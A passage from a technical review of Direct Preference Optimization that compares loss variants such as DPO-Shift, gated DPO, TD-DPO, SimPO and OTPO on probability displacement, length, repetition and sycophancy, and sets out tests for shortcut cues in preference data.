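| Where the failure appears | pairs in which the spurious feature points the other way | the chosen log-probability and the model's own answers |
| What may help | ties, or pairs that reverse the feature | a clearer contrast, or a loss that protects the chosen completion |

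A dataset can cause both failures, and fixing one can make the other worse. Razin and colleagues show that additional training pairs sometimes lower the probability of a chosen completion, most obviously when the same response is rejected under another prompt. The New South Wales pair guards against the rule "avoid Sydney", but it also counteracts the Australia pair to the extent that the model's hidden states for the two prompts are similar. This conflict should ease as the model learns to distinguish the prompts, and it is no reason to leave out such pairs.

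Displacement is harmless if the probability goes to answers of equal quality. A drop from 0.99 to 0.77 for "Yes" hardly matters if "yes" gains the difference. Displacement can help when the model's own answers are better than the chosen one. Open-ended requests have many acceptable answers, which may be why DPO often works well on them despite falling log-probabilities. In mathematics few answers are correct, so Razin and colleagues regard almost any displacement as catastrophic. They note that several groups found that DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks.

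A reward model trained on the same pairs scores answers rather than generating them, so it can't make the chosen completion less likely. Yuan and colleagues observe that its loss also constrains only the difference between scores, and they leave open how this affects the language model later trained on those scores.

### Weakening the push against the rejected completion

If the trouble comes from the rejected gradient, a natural remedy is to give it less weight. DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected completion's term in the loss by a factor f below 1:

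loss = −log σ(β × (gain of chosen − f × gain of rejected))

A gain here is the change in log-probability relative to the reference model. In the example with squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the chosen log-probability now changes by 4 − 5f and the rejected one by 5 − 9f, if C stays the same.

| Factor f | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
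| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 0.95 | −0.75 | −3.55 | +2.8 |
| 0.7 | +0.5 | −1.3 | +1.8 |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

A factor slightly below 1 only slows the fall, while a small one lets the rejected completion's log-probability rise. Yuan and colleagues propose another solution, dividing each gradient by its own norm. In the example, the chosen log-probability would then rise by 0.33 and the rejected one would fall by 0.5.

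Yang and colleagues prove the trade-off for a single step. Compared with DPO, the chosen log-probability improves whenever the two gradients have a positive inner product, but the margin usually grows less. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of test pairs from UltraFeedback with Llama 3-8B. A factor above 1 reverses the effect, and Llama 3-8B trained with a factor of 1.05 soon produced unreadable text.

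With a factor of 0.95, the trained model's perplexity on the chosen answers in the test set was 4.475, compared with 18.996 after DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so that mean was about 0.22 instead of 0.05. Answer quality improved much less. The table gives MT-Bench scores, judged by GPT-4o, for some of the 16 settings that Yang and colleagues tried.

| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
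|---|---|---|
| supervised tuning only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.513 | 6.875 |
| fixed factor of 0.5 | 6.118 | 6.150 |
| fixed factor of 0.9 | 6.738 | 6.725 |
| fixed factor of 0.95 | 6.444 | 6.875 |
| factor rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.519 | 7.044 |

Seven of the 16 settings beat DPO for Llama and three did for Qwen. Because the best setting differed between the models, this is modest evidence of an improvement. A factor of 0.95 kept the chosen answers much more probable but improved neither model's score. A separate comparison favoured DPO-Shift when the factor was close to 1, but the judge also saw the dataset's reference answer and rated how close each response was to it. That rewards a model for staying near the chosen answers, whatever their quality.

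On minimal pairs, DPO-Shift also stops the shared opening from cancelling, because the loss adds the opening's gain in full but subtracts only f times that gain. The remainder, (1 − f) times the gain, pushes the opening's probability up. This could prevent the drift described earlier, but it also trains the model to imitate the opening, including any errors the editor left in it.

### Easing off when the rejected completion is already improbable

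A fixed factor treats every pair alike. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, reduce the rejected term only when the rejected completion has become very improbable. Their factor, or gate, is

gate = σ(50 × (s − 0.10))

where s is the geometric mean of the rejected completion's token probabilities. At s = 0.2 the gate is 0.99 and training proceeds almost as in DPO. At 0.1 it is 0.5, and at 0.02 it is about 0.02. A second version replaces the mean with the probability at the lowest tenth of the tokens and uses a threshold of 0.005. In both versions the gate also slows the growth of the effective margin, so the loss keeps pushing the chosen completion up for longer.

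Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The table gives changes in log-probability on held-out data, with a column for unrelated responses.

| Training | Margin | Chosen | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| DPO with the gate on average probability | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
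| DPO with the gate on the lowest tenth | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

DPO produced a large margin by lowering the probability of nearly everything measured except the model's most likely outputs, whose log-probability rose by 5.85. The gated versions produced smaller margins but slightly raised the probability of the chosen completions. DPO-Shift barely helped in this experiment, although it had a large effect on other models and data in the paper that introduced it.

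Displacement varied widely without the gate. On the same preference data, DPO lowered the chosen log-probability by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, DPO raised the chosen log-probability by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B. With the gate, it rose in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. Language-model judges preferred the gated models in 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons, but this is limited evidence about answer quality because the comparisons used only 30 prompts.

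Mouiche and Bahi explain displacement by the squeezing effect, a term from Ren and Sutherland (2024). Pushing down an already improbable response takes little probability from it, and softmax, the formula that turns raw scores into probabilities, gives most of that probability to the likeliest outputs. Mouiche and Bahi reproduce this in a simple classifier by pushing down one class. Razin and colleagues object that DPO also pushes the chosen response up. They prove that in the simple setting Ren and Sutherland analysed, this upward push always keeps the chosen response from becoming less probable. Squeezing therefore can't be the whole reason the chosen completion loses probability, though it may well describe where that probability goes.

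The gate also works poorly on minimal pairs. Suppose a rejected completion has 50 tokens, 49 of them ordinary words with a probability of 0.8, and the edited token's probability has fallen to 0.0001. The geometric mean is still about 0.67, so the gate stays fully open. The version based on the lowest tenth also fails to detect the drop, because one token in 50 is only 2%. A builder could compute the gate from the edited tokens alone, but would have to mark them. Losses that weight tokens individually, which the next section covers, need similar information.

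### When other pairs cause the fall

The explanations so far concern the two completions of one pair. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) trace part of the displacement to interference between pairs. Their theory treats responses as independent of each other. In this theory, a response becomes more probable in a training step if it wins more often in the data than the current model predicts, so a response that always wins should gain probability.

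After one step on a single pair, the chosen response became more probable and the rejected one less probable. The probabilities of unrelated responses hardly changed, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more probable. After one step on the whole batch, many chosen responses had become less probable. Kim and colleagues attribute this to correlations in meaning, which let an update for one response affect the probabilities of others.

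Razin and colleagues saw the chosen completion's probability fall sharply when they trained on only one pair, so interference between pairs can't be necessary for the fall. However, they took up to 100 training steps, while Kim and colleagues took one. The two results are compatible if interference acts immediately and similarity within a pair adds to its effect as training continues. Interference is a realistic concern for edited datasets, because an editor following one instruction makes much the same change in thousands of pairs, and a phrase removed from one answer may belong in another pair's chosen answer.

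Kim and colleagues recommend improving the chosen responses. For each prompt, they sampled 16 new answers from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and kept whichever answer a reward model scored highest, including the original chosen one. They then repeated the process with the newly trained model.

| Training data | MMLU (academic subjects) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | IFEval (following instructions) |
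|---|---|---|---|
| original chosen answers | 64.0% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| one round of improvement | 62.9% | 80.8% | 76.2% |
| two rounds | 61.6% | 77.0% | 68.6% |

The first-round model beat the one trained on the original answers in 52.7% of comparisons, and the second-round model beat it in 58.6%. A model won a comparison if the best of its eight answers got a higher score from the same reward model that had selected the training data. Kim and colleagues see no consistent sign that the model learned to exploit the reward model, but the 7.6-point drop in instruction following after the second round is a reason for doubt. The comparison also measures reward, not the probability of the chosen answers, so it doesn't establish that better answers reduce displacement.

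## Length, stopping and repetition, and losses that limit them

When DPO lowers the probability of the chosen completion, that probability moves to other text, some of which is too long or repetitive. Minimal pairs don't prevent this. The pairs may contain a length cue that teaches the model to prefer longer answers, or training may change the probabilities of tokens that both completions share, including the end token. Both problems produce similar-looking answers but need different fixes.

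### How length enters the loss

The DPO margin is a sum over tokens, so a longer completion contributes more terms to it. Suppose training raised the log-probability of every token by 0.1 in both completions. A chosen completion of 20 tokens would gain 2.0 and a rejected one of 10 tokens would gain 1.0, so the margin would grow by 1.0 even though the model had not come to favour any particular word. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025) describe length bias this way in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*. DPO gives every token a weight of 1, and chosen completions are usually longer, so their total weight is larger.

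How a completion ends can matter more than its length. Suppose the rejected completion is "The capital of Australia is Canberra." and the chosen one adds "It lies inland." They first differ after "Canberra.", where the chosen completion has "It" and the rejected one has the end token, so the pair trains the model to continue where it would have stopped. If the end token has a probability of 0.9 there and "It" has 0.05, raising the raw score of "It" by 2 and lowering the end token's by 2 cuts the probability of stopping to 0.23. This adds only 4 to the margin, when a label probability of 0.9 at β = 0.1 requires a margin of about 22.

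Training pushes up the end token after "inland." in the chosen completion, but only by one minus its probability, which is 0.1 if the probability is already 0.9. It pushes the end token by −1 at the point where the rejected completion stops. Both points follow a full stop and a finished statement, and the network uses the same weights for both, so the model can easily learn to stop less often in general.

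### Evidence from 2024

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) were the first to study the problem in DPO, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two datasets of human preferences in which the chosen texts were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 in summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average. In the dialogue data, most of this growth came in the first tenth of a pass through the data.

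They also computed the reward implied by the trained model, which is β times a text's gain in log-probability over the reference model. On the dataset's own answers, this reward had little or no correlation with length. On answers that the trained model wrote, length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance. Checking only the model's scores on the training pairs can therefore miss the length bias.

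Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback and averaged the change in each token's log-probability. Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the end token's log-probability fell the most. It fell further with a smaller β, and the outputs grew longer. This is consistent with the loss formula, in which a label probability of 0.9 requires a margin of about 220 at β = 0.01. At that β, the Mistral model's answers became 75% longer, although its length-corrected win rate was also the best of those tested. At β = 0.005, the other model produced degenerate text.

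### Repetition in a model that ignores word order

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, show how DPO can produce repetition even when the preferred and rejected responses are the same length. They analyse a bag-of-words model, which has one score for each word. A word has the same probability at every position, and the probability of a sentence is the product of its words' probabilities.

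For example, suppose a vocabulary has five equally likely words: "the", "food", "was", "good" and "bad". The chosen sentence is "the food was good" and the rejected one is "the food was bad", so each starts with a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. The three shared words cancel in the loss. DPO raises the score of "good" and lowers the score of "bad" by the same amount, and leaves the other scores unchanged.

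| Scores of "good" and "bad" | Margin | "the food was good" | "the food was bad" | "good good good good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| +0.5 and −0.5 | 1 | 0.0022 | 0.0008 | 0.010 |
| +1 and −1 | 2 | 0.0020 | 0.0003 | 0.040 |
| +2 and −2 | 4 | 0.0006 | 0.00001 | 0.24 |
| +3 and −3 | 6 | 0.00007 | 0.0000002 | 0.57 |

At first the chosen sentence becomes more likely because "good" does. But the five probabilities have to sum to 1, so "the", "food" and "was" become less likely even though their scores stay the same. By the fourth row, "good" has risen from 0.20 to 0.70 and each shared word has fallen to 0.095. This fall lowers the probability of the chosen sentence, which contains all three shared words, but not that of the repetition, which contains none. If training continued to a margin of 22, the repetition would have a probability above 0.999 and the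 chosen sentence about 5 in a quadrillion.

Fisch and colleagues prove a general version for two texts of equal length. Each DPO step lowers an upper bound on the chosen text's probability, and the words that come to dominate are those whose count in the chosen text most exceeds their count in the rejected text. The chosen text's probability can still rise early on, as long as it stays below the bound. In the example, the bound falls from 1 to 0.0025 by the fourth row.

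Minimal pairs do particularly badly in this analysis. If the two sentences had four different words each and none in common, all four chosen words would gain probability equally. With a vocabulary of just those eight words, the chosen sentence's probability would rise from about 0.0002 towards 0.0039 and never fall.

The theorem keeps every text at the same length, but the same arithmetic applies to stopping. If an end token starts as a sixth equally likely item and both sentences finish with it, it behaves like any other shared word. At scores of +2 and −2, its probability drops from 0.167 to 0.087, and the average output grows from 5 words to 10.5, of which 70% are "good". The two sentences are equally long, so a length cue can't explain the longer output.

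A real language model takes word order into account, which removes much of the problem. It can raise the probability of "good" after "the food was" without raising it elsewhere, so neither the shared opening nor the end token has to lose probability. But the network uses the same weights in every context, so some of the increase can spread to places where "good" doesn't belong. How much spreads depends on how similarly the network represents those places and the one it was trained on. A real dataset also has many pairs, and a word that is on the chosen side of some and the rejected side of others gains little overall. The words most likely to become too probable in the wrong places are those that one editing instruction repeatedly adds to the chosen side.

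### What DPO did to the therapist model

Lai and colleagues measured these effects in July 2026 on their MEDA pairs, the lightly edited therapy answers described earlier. After DPO, the average answer in the 182 test dialogues grew from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens, and repeated sequences rose from 0.98% to 4.13% of all four-word sequences. Answers of 30 tokens or more increased from 4 to 19. A few very long answers could explain much of the rise in average length, since the 15 additional long answers would account for all of it if each were about 100 tokens longer. On 1,989 turns from real therapy sessions, average length rose from 10.3 to 19.3 tokens and repetition from 0.58% to 4.34%.

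In the dialogue about excavators with wings, the DPO-trained model corrected the child and then repeatedly asked what type of machine it was. Since the therapy's rules call for repeating the question, GPT-4.1 probably added such questions to many chosen answers. This fits the prediction that extra words in the chosen answers come to dominate the model's output, although it is only one example.

To test stopping directly, the researchers gave each model a complete reference answer and measured the probability of the end token right after it. That probability was much lower after DPO than before. They then let the models continue for 16 more tokens. The DPO-trained model more often generated all 16 without the end token's probability ever passing 0.3, so it was also less likely to stop later.

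Lai and colleagues attribute the damage to drift in the probabilities of the shared words. They compared DPO with their own loss, TD-DPO, on the words of the reference answers. Both changed the probabilities of the edited words by about the same amount, but DPO changed those of the shared words more.

A length cue could also explain these results, since the chosen answers in the training pairs were on average 27% longer than the rejected ones. DPO lengthened the model's answers by 86%, far more than this gap, but the models trained by Park and colleagues overshot a smaller gap by even more. The freely rewritten pairs offer a partial check because their length gap is about twice as large. DPO on those pairs produced answers averaging 19.2 tokens with 4.57% repetition, only slightly worse than on the minimal edits. If length alone were responsible, one might expect a larger increase, whereas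 similarity alone, as in the bag-of-words model, should have led to less repetition on the freely rewritten pairs. The length gap and the similarity changed at once, so the comparison doesn't rule out either explanation. Training DPO on pairs of matched length would be more informative.

### Comparing losses on the same pairs

The same study trained the therapist model with several alternatives to DPO. The last column gives the negative log-likelihood of real therapists' replies, where a lower value means the model still assigns such replies a high probability.

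| Loss | Main change from DPO | Average length in tokens | Repetition | Non-sycophancy rate | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (before preference training) | | 9.5 | 0.98% | 58.24% | 2.25 |
| DPO | | 17.8 | 4.13% | 86.81% | 2.71 |
| OTPO | more weight on words with a counterpart in the other answer | 16.0 | 1.93% | 90.11% | 3.55 |
| SimPO | averages over tokens, no reference model | 7.9 | 0.36% | 77.47% | 2.28 |
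| contrastive preference optimization | adds a likelihood term, no reference model | 8.8 | 0.26% | 80.77% | 2.32 |
| TD-DPO | more weight on edited words in the rejected answer, less on shared ones | 7.8 | 0.33% | 92.31% | 2.51 |

Three of the alternative losses kept answers short and repetition low despite the length gap in the data, so the gap doesn't lead to degeneration under every loss. It could still contribute to degeneration under DPO, because a different loss may also weaken the effect of a length cue.

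### Weighting edited and shared words

TD-DPO first finds the longest stretch of text that occurs in both completions, then repeats the search in what remains on either side. Text that matches counts as shared and the rest as edited. The chosen completion keeps its ordinary weight of 1 for every token. In the rejected one, edited tokens have a weight of 2 and shared tokens 0.5. With gains measured over the reference model as before, the margin becomes

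weighted margin = gain of chosen − 2 × gain of rejected's edited tokens − 0.5 × gain of rejected's shared tokens

The shared opening cancels in DPO, but here half of its gain remains in the margin, so the loss rewards the model for keeping the opening probable. DPO-Shift has a similar effect on the opening, but it also weakens the push against the edited words, while TD-DPO strengthens that push.

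Lai and colleagues also tried weighting only the chosen response, weighting both responses, and masking the shared tokens completely. The fourth column of the table shows the net weight on a shared opening, which is the chosen weight minus the rejected weight.

| Loss | Weight of shared tokens in chosen | Weight of shared tokens in rejected | Remainder for a shared opening | Average length | Repetition | Non-sycophancy rate |
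|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 0 | 17.8 | 4.13% | 86.81% |
| weights on both sides | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 11.0 | 1.41% | 90.11% |
| shared tokens masked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.3 | 0.45% | 87.91% |
| weights on chosen only | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 17.2 | 5.28% | 80.77% |
| weights on rejected only (TD-DPO) | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 7.8 | 0.33% | 92.31% |

In the first three rows, the shared opening cancels completely, so it can't explain why repetition falls steadily as the weight on shared tokens drops. The more likely cause is shared text after an edit, where the words match but their contexts differ. The double weight on edited tokens in the second and third rows may also have contributed. In the fourth row, the remainder is negative, so the loss improves when the opening becomes less probable. This variant gave the most repetition and the lowest non-sycophancy rate.

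Masking the shared tokens prevented most of the degeneration but lowered non-sycophancy by 4.4 points, or eight dialogues, compared with TD-DPO. Lai and colleagues explain that shared tokens anchor the rest of the answer. With a weight of zero on both sides, the loss does nothing to keep these tokens probable while the edited words change. Non-sycophancy also fell when they brought the weight close to zero on the rejected side alone. In that case, the chosen side keeps its full weight, so training can lower the loss a great deal just by making the shared tokens more likely, without changing how the model handles the edit.

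TD-DPO left real therapists' replies less likely than SimPO did, and it adds two weights to tune. Its text matching works well for an answer and its edited copy, but between two independent answers it would mostly find common phrases. TD-DPO also does little for a pair whose chosen text continues where the rejected text ends. In the example with "It lies inland.", raising "It" already takes probability from the end token, so halving the weight of the rejected end token only changes the push on its raw score from −1 to −0.95. Adding pairs in which the chosen text stops first is a better fix.

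### Evening out the lengths

SimPO divides each completion's log-probability by its number of tokens and sets a target for how far the chosen completion's average should exceed the rejected one's. In the earlier example where every token gained 0.1, both averages would rise by 0.1 and the difference wouldn't change. But the contributions of a shared opening cancel exactly only if the completions are equally long. If the chosen completion has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 16, each opening token has a weight of 0.05 in the chosen average and 0.0625 in the rejected one, so lowering the opening's probability slightly reduces the loss.

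On the MEDA pairs, SimPO kept repetition at 0.36%, but it left 17 fewer dialogues free of sycophancy than DPO did. This ranking depended on the base model, as SimPO did better than DPO with a Chinese version of Llama 3 (82.97% to 78.57%) and with Yi-1.5-9B (80.22% to 79.67%). Lai and colleagues used the same β of 0.08 for every loss, which may suit a loss that sums over tokens, like DPO, better than one that averages, like SimPO. On a separate multiple-choice dataset about sycophancy, they could identify which option the model had picked in 87.7% of SimPO's answers and 96.5% of DPO's, so SimPO may also have disturbed the answer format.

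Li and colleagues describe two other methods as ways of weighting tokens. SamPO randomly drops tokens from the longer completion until both have the same number. LD-DPO keeps all tokens but reduces the weight of those beyond the length of the shorter completion. Both methods suit minimal pairs poorly. If the chosen completion has 50 tokens and the rejected one 40, SamPO has a one in five chance of dropping any given chosen token, even if it is the only one that carries the intended distinction. LD-DPO weights tokens by position, so if an editor inserts a sentence near the beginning, it reduces the weight of the ending instead of the inserted sentence.

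The length penalty of Park and colleagues works on the pair as a whole:

loss = −log σ(β × m + α × (chosen length − rejected length))

When the chosen text is longer, the extra term already accounts for part of the preference, so the model needs a smaller margin. In the formula for the best model, the penalty multiplies a text's probability by exp(−α/β) for each token. With α at 0.01 and β at 0.1, an answer that is 20 tokens longer is exp(−2), or about 0.14, times as likely, other things being equal. In the experiments, penalised models had win rates close to 20% better on dialogue and 15% better on summaries than DPO with a β of 0.5, when their answers had the same average length. GPT-4 judged the answers and tends to favour longer ones, so an improvement at equal length is more credible than most. The builder still has to choose α, and too large a value would train the model to write answers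 that are too short.

Optimal-transport weighting (OTPO) gives the two completions the same total weight, equal to the length of the shorter one, but weights individual tokens differently. It matches the tokens of one completion with those of the other so as to minimise the total distance between their hidden states, and gives more weight to tokens with a close counterpart. Li and colleagues reason that whatever two answers have in common is more likely to concern the question. If both answers name Paris as the capital of France and one then lists writers born there, OTPO gives more weight to the statement about the capital.

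For two answers sampled from the same model, this assumption seems to work. On AlpacaEval 2, OTPO's length-corrected win rate was 2.6% to 10.9% higher than DPO's across two models and two datasets. In a minimal pair, however, the words the completions share don't express the distinction the pair is meant to teach. OTPO therefore gives more weight to the words that TD-DPO downweights, and many of them cancel or nearly cancel in the margin. In the MEDA experiments, OTPO's answers averaged 11.2 tokens with 0.59% repetition after training on freely rewritten pairs, but 16.0 tokens with 1.93% repetition after training on minimal edits. Most of the other losses produced somewhat shorter answers with the minimal edits. OTPO's weights are a poor fit for near-identical text, although it still reduced sycophancy more than DPO did.

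### Keeping the chosen text probable

Contrastive preference optimization adds a supervised term, the negative log-likelihood of the chosen completion, like the one that protected refusals in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. On the MEDA pairs, the method kept repetition at 0.26%, the lowest rate in the comparison. It also drops the reference model, so the added term may not be the only reason for the low rate.

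A supervised term can protect against runaway text, but it also trains the model to imitate everything in the chosen answers, including their length and the editor's other habits. After training on the freely rewritten pairs, whose chosen answers were 40% longer, the model's answers averaged 11.2 tokens instead of 8.8.

Fodeh and colleagues limit the imitation to the tokens that seem to need it. Their loss, TAB-PO, is meant for structured records:

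loss = DPO loss + λ × average of −log p(token), over chosen tokens with a probability below τ

The added term applies only while a token's probability is below the threshold τ, and λ sets its strength. It also applies to low-probability tokens in the shared opening, for which DPO has no term. DPOP is a variant of DPO that penalises a fall in the log-probability of the whole chosen completion. The table shows models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for assigning detailed labels to patient messages. Each score is an average over three runs.

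| Model | Before preference training | DPO | DPOP | TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.91 | 65.36 | 66.66 | 74.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.49 | 71.62 | 71.99 | 78.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.46 | 75.81 | 75.59 | 80.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.13 | 79.77 | 80.55 | 82.71 |

DPO lowered the score for three of these four models, and protecting the whole completion helped only a little. A completion's total log-probability can hold steady while one important label becomes unlikely, because the many brackets and field names offset the drop. TAB-PO raised the score for every model. Some of this gain may come from the extra supervised training on correct labels rather than from the contrast between the two records. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the score for finding the right passages fell slightly, from 88.59 to 88.03.

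The way Fodeh and colleagues built their pairs also guards against a length cue. Some rejected records lack an entry and others have one too many, so the chosen record is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter, and the model has to learn both when to continue and when to stop.

TAB-PO would be riskier on ordinary prose. In a structured record, an improbable chosen token is usually a correct label that is hard for the model to predict. In an edited answer, it may be a phrase that only the editor would use, or a step that lowers the chance of success, like the unlikely token Abdin and colleagues found in GPT-4o's solution. The added term would raise the probability of all of these tokens.

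APO-zero, the anchored loss from the CLAIR experiments, protects the chosen text without a separate supervised term. It pushes the chosen completion's probability up and the rejected one's down, and each push weakens as that completion's probability moves away from its value under the reference model. The strength of each push is σ(gain) × (1 − σ(gain)), where the gain includes β. Both strengths start at 0.25, so the pushes cancel on a shared opening, as they do in DPO. As the model learns to avoid the rejected completion, the downward push weakens and the shared opening is better protected. For example, when the chosen gain is 0.5 and the rejected gain is −2, the strengths are 0.235 and 0.105, which leaves a net upward push of 0.13 on the opening.

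APO-zero still sums gains over tokens, so it doesn't remove a length cue. In the CLAIR comparison, it beat DPO on benchmark accuracy, but the answers were far longer than those in MEDA. The advantage may not extend to stopping and repetition on very short answers.

### Giving the margin a finite target

All the trouble in the bag-of-words example comes from widening the margin too far, so another remedy is to say how wide it should be. Fisch and colleagues train a separate reward model on the preference pairs and then fit the language model to its scores:

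loss = (score of chosen − score of rejected − β × m)²

This loss is lowest when β × m equals the difference between the two scores, and it penalises margins above or below that point. If the scores differ by 0.1 and β is 0.1, the target margin is 1, and the bag-of-words model would stop in the second row of its table, close to the best point for the chosen sentence. With the same β, a score difference of 0.4 gives a target of 4, and nearly a quarter of the probability goes to "good good good good", so a finite target protects the chosen text only if the target is small.

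Fisch and colleagues tested the method on summaries, varying how often the longer one won. They relabelled the data with a reward model, treating its labels as correct, and drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The reward model favoured the longer summary in 61% of cases where the lengths clearly differed, so the sets that favoured short summaries were the most misleading. When the longer summary won no more than half the time, fitting the scores gave significantly better summaries than DPO, as rated by the same reward model.

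The best results on these misleading sets came from five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length cue. For each batch of pairs, the language model was trained to match whichever reward model it already matched best, while a further term kept it close to the reference model. When the training data favoured short summaries, the closest match was often a reward model with the opposite bias. On an ordinary dialogue dataset without an added length cue, the method did only slightly better than DPO, with 49.7% wins and 46.9% losses. The builder also has to train several reward models and know about the length cue in order to vary it between them.

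## Testing what the trained model learned

A loss that keeps answers short and the chosen text probable can still teach the wrong rule. Developers usually check for this by setting some pairs aside, training on the rest, and counting how often the model prefers the chosen completion in the held-out pairs. This would catch a model that had memorised its training pairs, but it misses shortcuts because the held-out pairs come from the same editor and contain the same by-products of editing.

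### Two rules with the same score

Suppose the chosen completion is longer in 95% of a dataset's pairs. A model that only compares lengths scores 95% on held-out pairs, and so does a model that judges correctness with a 5% error rate. Testing on 10,000 pairs instead of 1,000 measures both scores more precisely but doesn't distinguish the models. They differ most on the pairs in which the chosen completion is shorter. About 50 of 1,000 held-out pairs are like this, and the first model gets them all wrong while the second gets 47 or 48 right.

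*UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers with a comparison of this kind. It takes texts that contain a cue but have a label that contradicts it, and checks whether the classifier predicts the cue's usual label more often for them than for texts without the cue. A builder can score the exceptions in a preference dataset in the same way. A set of minimal pairs may contain no exceptions, in which case the builder has to make some.

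A very high score on held-out pairs can be a warning sign, as Curci and colleagues argued about models trained on answers from two fixed generators.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, measured how much such test scores can mislead. They edited test examples from ten language datasets by hand, usually so that the right answer changed. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set. The last column of the table gives the share of sets in which the model got every version right.

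| Dataset | Original test | Edited examples | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (sentiment of film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English (sentence structure) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Model scores on the edited examples were lower for all ten datasets, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. When the researchers took four of the tests, their own scores fell by at most 6.8 points, so the edited examples were not much harder for people. Most of the edited examples took one to three minutes each to write.

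Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets can show that a model learned a wrong rule but can't confirm that it learned the right one, since nobody can write every possible edit. They also kept similar contrast sets out of the training data, because a model could learn a new simple rule from them. Training on minimal pairs removes that safeguard. Testing on more minimal pairs from the same editor is then just an ordinary held-out test, so the test pairs have to differ deliberately from the training pairs.

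### Five tests in order

1. Remove the suspected cue, or make it equal in both completions.
2. Reverse the cue, so that it marks the worse completion.
3. Test the same distinction in other words and at other positions.
4. Have the model answer new prompts, and score the answers for the intended behaviour.
5. Compare length, repetition and unrelated abilities with those of the reference model.

The first two tests work best on the same pairs, much as the hotel experiment tested one task with the correlation intact, removed and reversed. Suppose an editor created the training pairs by correcting wrong answers and always added a sentence. The builder takes 200 new pairs and writes three versions of each, with the correct answer one sentence longer than the wrong one, equally long, and one sentence shorter. The trained model prefers the correct answer in 95%, 70% and 40% of pairs, respectively.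 These invented scores are close to the 100%, 70% and 40% expected if the model recognises the correct answer in 40% of pairs and otherwise chooses the longer one, guessing when the lengths are equal.

The middle score alone would have looked like a moderate success. Moving one sentence from the correct answer to the wrong one lowers the score from 95% to 40%, so the move changes the model's choice in at least 55% of the pairs. Other patterns of scores require different fixes.

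| Cue as in training | Cue removed | Cue reversed | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 93% | the cue has little influence |
| 95% | 70% | 40% | the model has partly learned the distinction and otherwise uses the cue |
| 95% | 50% | 5% | the model uses the cue and has not learned the distinction |
| 95% | 93% | 10% | the model has learned the distinction, but the cue overrides it |
| 95% | 65% | 94% | removing the cue probably damaged the test pairs |

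With 200 pairs, each score has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so the small differences in the first row mean nothing.

For a DPO-trained model, the builder also has to decide what counts as a preference. Comparing the total probabilities of the two completions favours shorter text, so it would make the model look better than it is when the correct answer is the shorter one. The margin corrects for that, but it measures only what training changed, so a model can have a negative margin on a pair and still give the correct answer the higher probability. It is safer to report both measures.

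Ties, which are pairs whose two completions are equally good, can be used to test a model without a correct answer. Moya and colleagues hold back a set of ties and average the square of β × m over them. A model that treats the two completions in each tie alike scores 0. If β × m is 1 or −1 in every tie, the score is 1, and the model in effect gives one completion a 73% chance of being better. Squaring removes the sign, so a builder worried about length bias should also average β × m without squaring it, always putting the longer completion first.

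### A shortcut that disappears with the cue

In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) found the fourth pattern in real models. They trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which a note reading "(Reward: 5)" always followed the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" followed the others. Every training answer was correct. When tested without the notes, the models answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly on average. When a wrong option carried the high reward instead, they chose it 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 16% for models trained without notes.

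Testing with the cue removed would not have revealed this at all, though the result depended on the task. On mathematics questions, training with a note that was always right also reduced accuracy when the note was removed, to between 32% and 41%, compared with 81% to 87% after training with a note that was right only half the time.

Removing one form of the cue may not be enough. A Qwen3 model trained on the reward notes also followed star ratings on 91% of questions and labels such as "Quality: High" on 80%, although it had seen neither in training. By analogy, deleting bullet points from the test pairs but leaving the headings may not remove the cue.

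Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but Jia and Wu also ran DPO on 8,000 questions. The chosen completion was the correct letter and the rejected one was a wrong letter, so each pair differed in a single token. The table shows how often a given wrong letter had the highest score, first without notes and then with the high reward next to it.

| Training | No notes | High reward on the wrong option |
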